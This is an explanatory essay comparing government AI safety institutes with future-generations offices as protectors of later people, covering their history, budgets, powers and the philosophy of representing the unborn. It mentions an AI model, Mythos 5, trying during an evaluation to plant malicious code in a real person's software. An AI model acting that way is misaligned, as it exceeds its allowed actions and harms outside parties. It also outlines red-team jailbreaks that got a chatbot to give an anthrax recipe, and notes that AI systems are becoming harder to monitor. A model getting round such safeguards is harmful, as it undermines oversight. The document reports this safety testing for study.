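# AI safety institutes and future-generations bodies as guardians of the long term

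## What the two kinds of institution are

An AI safety institute is a government body of technical researchers that tests advanced AI systems and advises the state. A future-generations body is a public office or committee with a broad duty to protect the interests of future people. Governments set up the institutes quickly, from late 2023 onwards, in response to AI. Parliaments began creating future-generations bodies in the 1990s, mostly with the environment and long-term public policy in mind. Neither kind was designed both to deal with AI and to protect future people, but they are the public bodies that come closest to doing both.

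### Why the unborn might need a guardian

A guardian, in the ordinary legal sense, acts for someone who cannot act for themselves, such as a small child or an adult in a coma. The guardian makes decisions and goes to court on the ward's behalf, and must act in the ward's interest. Extending this to people who do not exist yet is partly a metaphor, though at least one legislature has put it into law. The Welsh act of 2015 that created a Future Generations Commissioner requires the commissioner to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs.

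The argument for having such a person is that people not yet born cannot vote, join a party, lobby, strike, sue or take their money elsewhere. Most politically neglected groups can do at least one of these things. Elected politicians face voters every four or five years, so a policy that imposes burdens today and brings benefits in 2090 has few natural supporters. Political theorists call this bias towards people alive now "presentism".

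The tilt toward the present may not be so bad, because most people care about their children and grandchildren, and that care provides some of the protection a guardian would. But it presumably weakens after two or three generations, and it doesn't help when people fail to notice that they are harming future generations.

The comparison with a child's guardian is also imperfect. A child can grow up and complain, but nobody from 2150 can dismiss a commissioner for doing a bad job, so the commissioner answers only to the living. The commissioner has to guess what future people would want. The usual solution is to defend long-run interests that almost anybody would have, whatever their tastes: survival, resources, working institutions and the freedom to make their own choices.

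AI affects future generations because some decisions about it are hard to reverse. For example, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls such models "difficult to control once released" and identifies weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of ten gaps in British arrangements. If copies of a dangerous model are still in circulation decades from now, the people living with them will have had no say in the release.

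### How AI safety institutes arose and what they do

The British institute came first, by a few days at most. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, it grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. That November he announced the institute at Bletchley Park, during a summit of world leaders on AI safety. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described recent advances in AI as "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". The institute was meant to give the state its own people who could anticipate such advances.

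That body is AISI, which was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fit its focus on risks to security.

The United States announced its own AI safety institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported its director's resignation in July 2026. It was renamed again in autumn 2026, with the initials CAISSI. Around the same time, a White House directive of 29 September 2026 had federal agencies change the term "artificial intelligence" to "super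 intelligence", as The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) described.

Ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their efforts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a forum for comparing methods and running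 joint tests, and has no authority over its members or over companies.

An AI safety institute's main work is pre-deployment evaluation, testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public gets it. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Institutes need separate tests for what a model can do and for how easily someone can get it to do what its makers have forbidden.

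To measure a model's ability, testers give it a task and see how far it gets. One AISI task is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

To test safeguards, a "red team" plays the attacker. The Star describes one such session in May 2026. Four researchers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. AISI passes findings like this to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and by March 2026 it had tested more than 30, according to DSIT's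 annual report (2026).

Besides testing, the AI Security Institute does research on how to keep AI systems under human control, on their power to change people's opinions, and on how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. It has more than £15 million to give in grants to outside researchers. It publishes some evaluation tools openly, including a software framework called Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes already use. It shares much of what it learns about particular models only with certain government agencies and companies.

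AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### How future-generations bodies arose and what they do

Finland has the oldest of these bodies that is still running. Its Parliament created the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, as a temporary body to reply to a government report on the country's long-term prospects. The committee became permanent in 2000, and seventeen members of parliament sit on it. The government submits a report on the future once each electoral term, and the committee prepares Parliament's answer. It also studies the effects of new technology on society and gives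 opinions to other committees. It seldom handles bills, so its influence depends on other politicians reading and using its work.

Israel and Hungary set up future-generations offices with stronger powers, though neither office still exists in its original form. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. The commission could examine bills, demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion. In a busy legislature, asking for time came close to a power to delay bills. Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, mostly about the environment, and comment on draft laws.

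The Welsh commissioner is now the best-known model. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to set well-being goals and take account of the long term when pursuing them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, started work in February 2016. The commissioner advises these bodies, monitors their progress and can formally review how a body is carrying out its duty. If a review leads to a recommendation, the body must publish a response. It must also take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same goal. These duties apply only to public bodies in Wales, so they do not cover an AI company in San Francisco or, for the most part, the UK government. The act does not mention AI.

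The idea was raised at the United Nations before any of these offices existed. Malta proposed a guardian for future generations during preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, but the proposal failed. Secretary-General António Guterres revived the idea in 2021 by proposing a declaration and a special envoy. The General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

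The Declaration defines future generations as people who do not yet exist, which excludes today's children, and commits governments to weigh their interests when making decisions. It is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. In it, the member states also took note of the plan for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who can persuade, convene and publicise to support the Declaration's implementation. Most of what the member states agreed about AI that day went into a separate annex, the Global Digital Compact.

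### Five bodies side by side

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis | Staff | Yearly budget | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office; DSIT until 2026 | No act of its own | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million, before an extra £120 million in October 2026 | Tests models with the developers' consent; research; advice to government |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | Executive decision; a bill to put it into law cleared a House committee in June 2026 | Fewer than AISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Tests models under agreements with developers; guidance and voluntary standards |
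| Welsh commissioner | Act of 2015; in office since February 2016 | Separate public office with Welsh Government funding | Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 | About 30 | Under £2 million | Advice, monitoring and reviews; public bodies have to answer recommendations |
| Finnish committee | 1993; permanent since 2000 | Parliament of Finland | Parliament's rules of procedure | 17 members of parliament and a small secretariat | Part of Parliament's own budget | Answers the government's report on the future; studies technology; opinions to other committees |
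| UN envoy | Declaration of September 2024 | UN Secretary-General | General Assembly resolution, not binding on states | The Declaration sets none | The Declaration sets none | Advocacy, advice and convening |

For most of its life, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was a directorate of DSIT. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In October 2026 AISI's website still gave the outdated description of it as a directorate of DSIT.

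Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* said AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two announcements are compatible because the new office contains the prime minister's staff and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Both described the move as still to come. The best sign that it has happened is that the Cabinet Office published a September notice about AISI's leadership, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). So AISI is now much closer to the prime minister than it was at the start of the year.

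The move did not change the legal basis. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers, and Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. CAISSI may be established in statute sooner. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. This is an early step, and many bills go no further.

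Sources put CAISSI's yearly budget at either $10 million or about $15 million. The lower figure is the money Congress appropriates each year. The higher figure adds half of a loan spread over two years, which implies a loan of roughly $10 million in total. The lower figure is better for comparing the bodies over time, because the loan runs out.

AISI's funding figures also vary by source. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The Star reports £360 million, which appears to be a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at that rate. The extra £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is also a lump sum, so it should not be added to the yearly figure. At the exchange rate The Star used, £66 million is about $88 million, which is nearly nine times CAISSI's appropriation, or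 about six times its budget with the loan. It is also more than thirty times the budget of the Welsh commissioner, whose remit covers health, transport, housing and much else.

### Five tests for a guardian

Budgets and founding dates do not settle which of these bodies would protect later people better. Five tests get closer to it.

Expertise comes first because a guardian that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one is not much use, however good its intentions. Expertise requires both staff who can test a frontier model and access to the model early enough for the result to matter, and a body might have only one of these.

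Independence from government matters when a body finds something ministers would rather not hear. It depends on who appoints and dismisses the head, who sets the budget, and whether the body can publish findings that embarrass the people it reports to.

The same worry applies to pressure from industry. Companies can steadily bend the work of a public body that oversees them towards their own interests, which political scientists call capture. This doesn't require bribery, since shared staff, shared assumptions and dependence on favours are enough. The test of resistance to industry conflicts with the test of expertise. AISI's knowledge of unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. An institute that annoyed those companies often enough might become more independent but less informed.

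Durability matters more for bodies that guard the long term than for most public bodies, because the people they protect will be alive long after the current government has left office. It depends heavily on statutory footing, which means that an act of the legislature establishes the body and its powers. A minister alone cannot then remove them, though the legislature can still repeal the act.

The last quality is the ability to speak for long-run interests, which is the hardest to measure. A body could be expert, independent, incorruptible and permanent and still spend all its time on next year's cyberattacks. Its ability to speak for long-run interests depends on whether its mandate lets it raise harms that will fall mainly on people decades or centuries from now, whether it does so in practice, and whether anyone with power has to reply.

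## The case for technical AI institutes

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart has a mandate to speak for people not yet born. Supporters of the institutes can reply that they don't need one. Their case has four steps:

1. The gravest thing future people could lose soon is a good future itself, spoiled by an AI catastrophe.
2. Nobody can guard against a danger they cannot measure.
3. Only a technical body with access to the models can measure this danger.
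4. So a technical body with that access protects the unborn, whether or not its mandate names them.

Such a catastrophe would also kill people alive today, so even a government that cared only about its present citizens would have reason to fund an institute. The institute would protect future generations as a by-product. This makes the case for it easier to make, because supporters wouldn't have to convince anyone that governments have duties to people in 2150.

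### Why a government would want its own testers

When DSIT founded AISI in 2023, it gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The minister's foreword mentions future generations only as people who will enjoy AI's benefits. Elsewhere, the founding paper notes that some experts fear a loss of control over advanced systems, with catastrophic and permanent consequences. This fear bears on the survival of future generations because permanent consequences would affect them too.

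DSIT argues for testing AI models inside government because developers' own tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only a state holds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the American version of the argument. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had warned of this for over a year, but the White House still had to hurriedly assemble a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure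 still had no access to Mythos.

IFP blames a gap in knowledge. Companies keep much of what they know secret because they are competing, and officials get only rare, sanitised briefings. Nobody in government has the resources to work out, say, how capable a freely downloadable model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. IFP estimates that the American institute, called CAISI at the time, would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter, to do all of it. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI.

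IFP argues from American security and competitiveness, without appealing to future generations. Under the four-step argument, that shouldn't matter as long as the same work also protects future generations.

### What preventing a catastrophe is worth to the living

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use numbers to support the claim that concern for people alive today is enough to justify government spending on prevention. Shulman was then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They advise longtermists, people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, to base what they ask of governments on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

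Shulman and Thornley begin with estimates for the next hundred years, mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which at a constant rate is roughly 1.85% per decade. They assume that each event would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

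They propose that the United States spend under $400 billion over the decade on things like vaccines, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume this would cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

To price that cut they use the value of a statistical life, which government agencies work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $7 million. That happens to be the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses. The calculation then runs:

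- Lives saved, on average: 0.1% × 5/9 gives each American a cut in risk of about 0.055%, and 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500.
- Value of those lives: 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.
- Value after discounting for a ten-year wait at 7% a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

Each dollar spent on the package brings about $1.60 of benefit. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. That share is worth $517 billion, so the benefits would exceed the cost even for a government that gave no weight to people born later.

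Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious, and they think less cautious ones are more realistic. Changing the inputs one at a time makes it clear which matters most:

| Input | Cautious value | Less cautious value | Benefit per dollar after changing this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | $8.10 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million | $2.70 |
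| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% | $2.40 |
| All three together | | | About $20 |

The result depends heavily on the estimated cut in risk, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Economists have studied for decades how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, and official guidance sets the discount rates. For the cut in risk, Shulman and Thornley offer a thought experiment in which the reader imagines a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This may well be true, but there is nothing to check it against. At the cautious settings, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one world in 1,600. If the real figure is one in 10,000, the package loses most of its money.

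The case for pandemic prevention can fall back on the historical record, but AI has no comparable record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures cost. This calculation doesn't require guesses about unprecedented events.

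AI is also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance and about $300 billion for biosecurity, so the ratio of 1.6 is mostly a finding about pandemics. Their method still works for AI spending alone. At the cautious settings, $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. IFP's institute, at $84 million a year for ten years, would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 770,000. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so the same spending there would have to cut the risk by about five times as much to break even.

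These thresholds are low enough to be a little suspicious. Nobody can tell a 1-in-770,000 improvement from no improvement, or from slight harm. An institute could do harm by giving false confidence in a dangerous model, or through an accident in its own tests. AISI (2026) reported that in July 2026, during one of the institute's evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person outside the test. The attempt caused no real-world damage. The arithmetic does show that money is a poor objection to an institute, because one that reduces the risk of catastrophe by any noticeable amount is worth many times its budget.

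*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar result for AI alone. Jones, a Stanford economist, models people who divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off extinction risk about ten years away. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing this risk. Across 10 million runs of the model with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Effectiveness is therefore the weak point of this argument too, and neither paper estimates how much a testing institute in particular would achieve.

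### How well the premises hold up

The claim that an AI catastrophe is the gravest near-term loss depends on estimates like Ord's. Ord estimates that AI is more than three times as likely as engineered pandemics to destroy humanity's potential. The estimate for nuclear war falls from 5% to 0.1% when it counts only wars from which humanity never recovers. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are opinions about something that has never happened, but they are high enough to put AI at or near the top of any list of such risks.

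It is less obvious how much future there is to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that high extinction risk lowers the value of preventing any one extinction, because another danger will probably come later. In the simplest model, where every century carries the same risk, eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, rejects the argument. The premise that much of the future is at stake is strongest if AI brings a temporary peak in risk, after which survivors can expect a long future.

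Some long-run harms are not catastrophes in this sense. DSIT's foreword warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, or help people who want to undermine trust in society. If a small group used AI to take lasting control of a country, later generations there could lose their freedom to choose without anyone dying. Shulman and Thornley's calculation would put that loss at zero, because it counts only deaths in events that kill at least 5 billion people. DSIT did tell AISI to study effects on democracy and to develop ways of measuring diffuse social harms, but testing a model before release is a poor way to learn how ten years of its use will affect a parliament.

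Without measurements, governments will probably struggle to aim their precautions well or to persuade voters to accept the expensive ones. This is more believable than the claim that "nobody can guard against a danger they cannot measure", because some precautions do not depend on measurement. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a disaster and rebuild afterwards. A refuge is useful even against dangers nobody has thought of. A legislature can also restrict a technology because it does not know how dangerous it is.

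DSIT conceded in 2023 that evaluations alone could not make AI safe, and that AISI would neither certify a model as safe nor take responsibility for releases. AISI relies on others to act on its results and has no power to make them do so. Its supporters reply that companies often do act. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is progress, though the institute still found a way round the rules of every system it tested.

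Companies have the best access to frontier models, and outside groups such as the non-profit METR also test them. IFP itself says that industry already excels at testing general capabilities, and would assign few of the American institute's staff to that work. Government has the advantage when a test needs classified knowledge, or when the public needs a result from someone with nothing to sell. That is a good reason to have a government institute, but the claim that only government can do the measuring is too strong. Even good access may not be enough. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI warned that several properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening.

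The remaining argument is that protecting the living also protects the unborn. Shulman and Thornley defend it partly on the grounds that work on AI safety and pandemics is a high priority whether the aim is to save lives now or to prevent extinction. They also expect diminishing returns. If an engineered germ has a 10% chance of breaking out and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. A government that paid for everything worthwhile to the living would therefore have achieved most of the possible reduction in risk.

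Jones's figures fit this. Giving weight to just one future generation, equal in number to the people now alive, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. Diminishing returns are built into the model, so these figures illustrate the claim more than they confirm it. The reduction of 0.11 percentage points may also matter to people whose existence depends on it, even if taxpayers consider it trivial.

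People alive today may therefore be willing to pay less than they owe future generations. At a 7% discount rate, a death a century from now counts for less than 1/860 of a death today, which is hard to defend as a measure of what anyone owes the person who dies. Shulman and Thornley answer that a democratic government cannot impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in extinction risk, because it would lose their support. They propose that longtermists persuade people to pay voluntarily for measures that mainly help later generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

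The philosopher Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today might rationally accept the risk of launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which allows up to a 97% risk of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%. The calculation deliberately leaves out future people, who would lose everything if the gamble failed. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent.

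Supporters of the institutes can partly answer this objection with Bostrom's own more detailed models. In these models, the best launch date depends on the initial risk and how fast safety work reduces it, and many settings favour a short pause before full deployment. Even someone who cared only about people alive today would need good estimates of both to know how long to wait.

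## The case for guardians with a broad mandate

Supporters of AI safety institutes treat the protection of people not yet born as a by-product of protecting people alive now. González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), in *Institutions for Future Generations*, call institutions of this kind "future-beneficial" and reserve "future-focused" for those whose main purpose is to look after later people. A government that protects its present citizens from AI will go only as far as their interests require, and on Bostrom's simplest calculation those interests could justify gambling with the lives of everyone who might come later. This is the argument for a guardian whose job is to protect people not yet born.

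### Presentism and its causes

The standard diagnosis comes from the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Representing Future Generations* (2010) traces presentism, the bias towards people alive now, to four features of democracy. People prefer benefits soon to benefits later, and a responsive government will act on that preference. Supporters of democracy tend to think that the people who live under a law are its best judges, which gives no weight to people who can't yet say how it affects them. Officials hold power for a few years, so even the well-meaning ones want results before they leave. Finally, older people are numerous, and they win policies such as pensions funded from current taxes, which are paid for by younger workers and by children who have no vote.

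Thompson separates presentism from ordinary short-sightedness. When a country neglects its own citizens' old age, a politician can appeal to their self-interest, because the people who pay now will benefit later. That appeal doesn't work when the beneficiaries are not yet born, because the people who pay won't be the ones who benefit. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument therefore addresses short-sightedness but not presentism, so they have to rely on voluntary giving for measures that mainly help future generations.

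The diagnosis needs some qualifying. Democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children, according to the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025). They also differ considerably from one another. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, notes that elections cannot explain why some democracies run up more debt than others, because all of them hold elections. He also cites an experiment in which people seemed to value future lives less than present ones, mostly because they doubted that the future people would exist or that the spending would reach them. The preference disappeared after controlling for this doubt. If that is right, voters neglect the future more out of uncertainty than selfishness, and an office could do some good just by reporting credibly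 on the future.

Presentism also has a good side. Thompson notes that democracies are less willing than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant ideal, and anyone who designs a guardian for the future should want to preserve that reluctance.

### Thompson's trustees

Thompson wants the present generation to act as a trustee of the democratic process, rather than have anyone represent the whole range of later people's interests. The trustee's task is to ensure that later citizens have at least as much capacity to decide things together as citizens have now. He borrows this standard from John Locke, who allowed people to take land as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. A more demanding version would have each generation maximise its successors' control, up to the point where its own control starts to shrink. Under either version, a trustee doesn't have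 to guess what people in 2150 will want, because it is enough to know that they will need some way of deciding.

Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future. Thompson objects that nobody can say how many seats the future deserves or who should elect the people who fill them. One proposal would let members of environmental groups elect them, giving those members two votes each and everyone else one. Thompson prefers a body outside the legislature, modeled on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who could veto laws and force proposals onto the agenda on behalf of the common people. The closest modern equivalents are an expert commission, which has more knowledge, and an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, which more closely resembles the people it represents.

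He sketches several powers for such trustees and calls them speculative:

- They could temporarily halt a measure that would seriously damage later citizens' capacity to govern themselves, and judges would then review the challenge.
- They could require a "posterity impact statement", in which a government justifies any such damage and shows that no less harmful option was available at reasonable cost.
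- They could make a government that had done the damage pay into a fund for repairing democratic institutions.

Trustees could have too much power and use it for their own ends, or too little to achieve anything. Thompson thinks the second danger is more likely.

Thompson's trustee of democracy would treat a lasting, AI-assisted seizure of power as a central harm, and a testing laboratory is poorly placed to notice one. But the trustee would have no particular mandate to address an engineered plague or human extinction, except in the narrow sense that the people killed could no longer vote. That is one reason to want a guardian with a broader mandate.

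### Speaking for people who do not exist

Proxy representation means taking part in politics on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey's *Enfranchising the future* distinguishes two arguments for extending it to the unborn. The argument from justice is that the living owe later people something and are failing to deliver it, and that a representative would help. The argument from democracy is that a decision is legitimate only when everyone it affects has a say, so leaving out the people of 2150 makes today's decisions less legitimate, whether or not a representative would improve them.

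Both arguments rest on the powerlessness of people who cannot vote, lobby or sue. The Brundtland Commission, which popularised the idea of sustainable development, wrote in 1987 that "we act as we do because we can get away with it". *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) reports that 81 of 196 national constitutions mention future generations and about 32 impose a duty towards them, but concludes that these promises remain unfulfilled.

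Constitutional promises to future generations need someone to press for their enforcement. In a 1993 case over logging licences, the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue for themselves and for generations yet unborn. Future people can therefore sue if a court accepts a proxy for them. But courts rarely go this far. They have usually left enforcement to legislatures, because the harm is hard to trace and the trade-offs are complicated.

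An ordinary public agency is a poor substitute for a proxy who represents future people. Its principals, as economists call the people who set its task, fund it and can dismiss its head, are all alive today. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, argues that public decision-makers answer mainly to present voters and interest groups, whatever they say about posterity. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety institute. Its staff may care deeply about the next century and act in good faith, but if a minister wants to know about this year's threats, they will spend the year on those.

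Zwarthoed thinks a separate representative of future generations would help even if legislators meant well, because people misjudge the effects of their own policies, tend to do so in their own favour, and need somebody to point this out. Politicians who know they will have to justify a decision to such a representative may also consider the future while they are still drafting.

Youth quotas in parliament, which some theorists propose as a way to protect future generations, may not remove the need for a separate office. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report mixed evidence on whether the young discount the future less than the old. The young also have interests of their own. They may prefer to spend money on flood walls, which would protect them in middle age, when cutting emissions would do more for people in 2150.

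### Why the mandate should not name a danger

The argument from ignorance is that nobody knows which danger will matter most to people a century from now, so a legislature that writes one danger into a guardian's mandate will probably choose the wrong one, likely whatever worries people that year. When Wales passed its future-generations act in 2015, most people who wanted such a law were thinking about the environment and public health, and few would have listed AI among the main dangers. An office with a mandate to guard the climate would have needed permission to work on AI, but the Welsh act names general goals, so the commissioner's office could take it up without new legislation. The office has helped with AI training for Welsh public servants.

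González-Ricoy argues more generally that independent bodies are more flexible than fixed rules because they can respond to new information, and that this flexibility matters more for longer-term policies, since more will change over time.

The argument is stronger the less people know about which long-term risks are greatest. Ord's estimates put the risk from AI well above the risk from engineered pandemics, and anyone who accepts them knows quite a lot about where to look and should want a specialist. Those who regard the estimates as educated guesses have more reason to want a generalist as well. Even then, a broad mandate only allows a guardian to turn to a different risk, and doesn't give it the knowledge to recognize when it should. A small office could also study only a few risks closely, even if its mandate covered all of them.

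Broad mandates also have a political drawback. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that bodies with sweeping mandates make good representatives, because it is hard to tell whether they are doing their job. Their example is the Israeli commission, which could comment on every field except defence and foreign affairs. Parliament closed it partly because members thought it had too much authority to interfere with their work.

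### The legitimacy objection

People in 2150 can neither appoint a guardian nor dismiss one. A politician who claims to speak for the people of Cardiff, by contrast, has asked them first, and they can vote for somebody else next time. The living can't check the guardian's work against what future people would want, because nobody knows what that is. Later people will presumably disagree about taxes and energy, just as people do now.

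The political theorist Anja Karnein warns that officials who speak for people who can never contradict them may use the role to promote their own causes. A commissioner who dislikes motorways, for example, could claim that future generations would oppose them. In a passage that González-Ricoy quotes, Karnein worries that officials will find the role "a convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries".

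A more philosophical difficulty is that large policies change who is born, because they change who meets whom and when they have children. If a reckless energy policy leads to a poorer world full of people who would otherwise never have existed, it is hard to say which of them the policy made worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers believe it can be overcome, for example by assigning rights to whoever will be alive rather than to particular individuals. Thompson avoids it by having trustees protect a process, which doesn't require them to identify anybody.

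González-Ricoy and Gosseries defend future-generations bodies by comparing the unborn to an unconscious patient. A surgeon may operate without the patient's consent if the operation serves the patient's interests, and serving later people's interests might likewise substitute for their consent. The comparison is useful but limited, because surgeons have a clearer idea of what their patients need than guardians have of what later people will need, and because patients can usually complain after they wake up.

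Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, answer the objection by limiting the guardian's powers. An ombudsman investigates and recommends but cannot punish or compel anyone. They argue that this makes the office easier for parliaments to accept and to reconcile with various ideas of democratic legitimacy. Drawing on ombudsmen in other fields, they also argue that the office can still make a political difference.

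I think the office can be weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to be worth having, because a minister who follows an ombudsman's advice still makes the decision and answers to voters for it. But González-Ricoy is right that advisory bodies raise some questions of legitimacy. One that wasted public money or exceeded its powers would deserve criticism even if it never compelled anyone to act.

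The other main reply limits what the guardian may defend. We can't know what people's tastes will be in 2150, but Thompson thinks it safe to assume that they won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. González-Ricoy argues that the living owe future people enough to live on, defined by things like basic needs, but not equality with the present. Such a limit requires far less guesswork and leaves officials less room to pursue their own causes. Theorists still disagree about where to set the minimum. Some would require only that future people avoid deprivation, while John Rawls included whatever a society needs to maintain just institutions.

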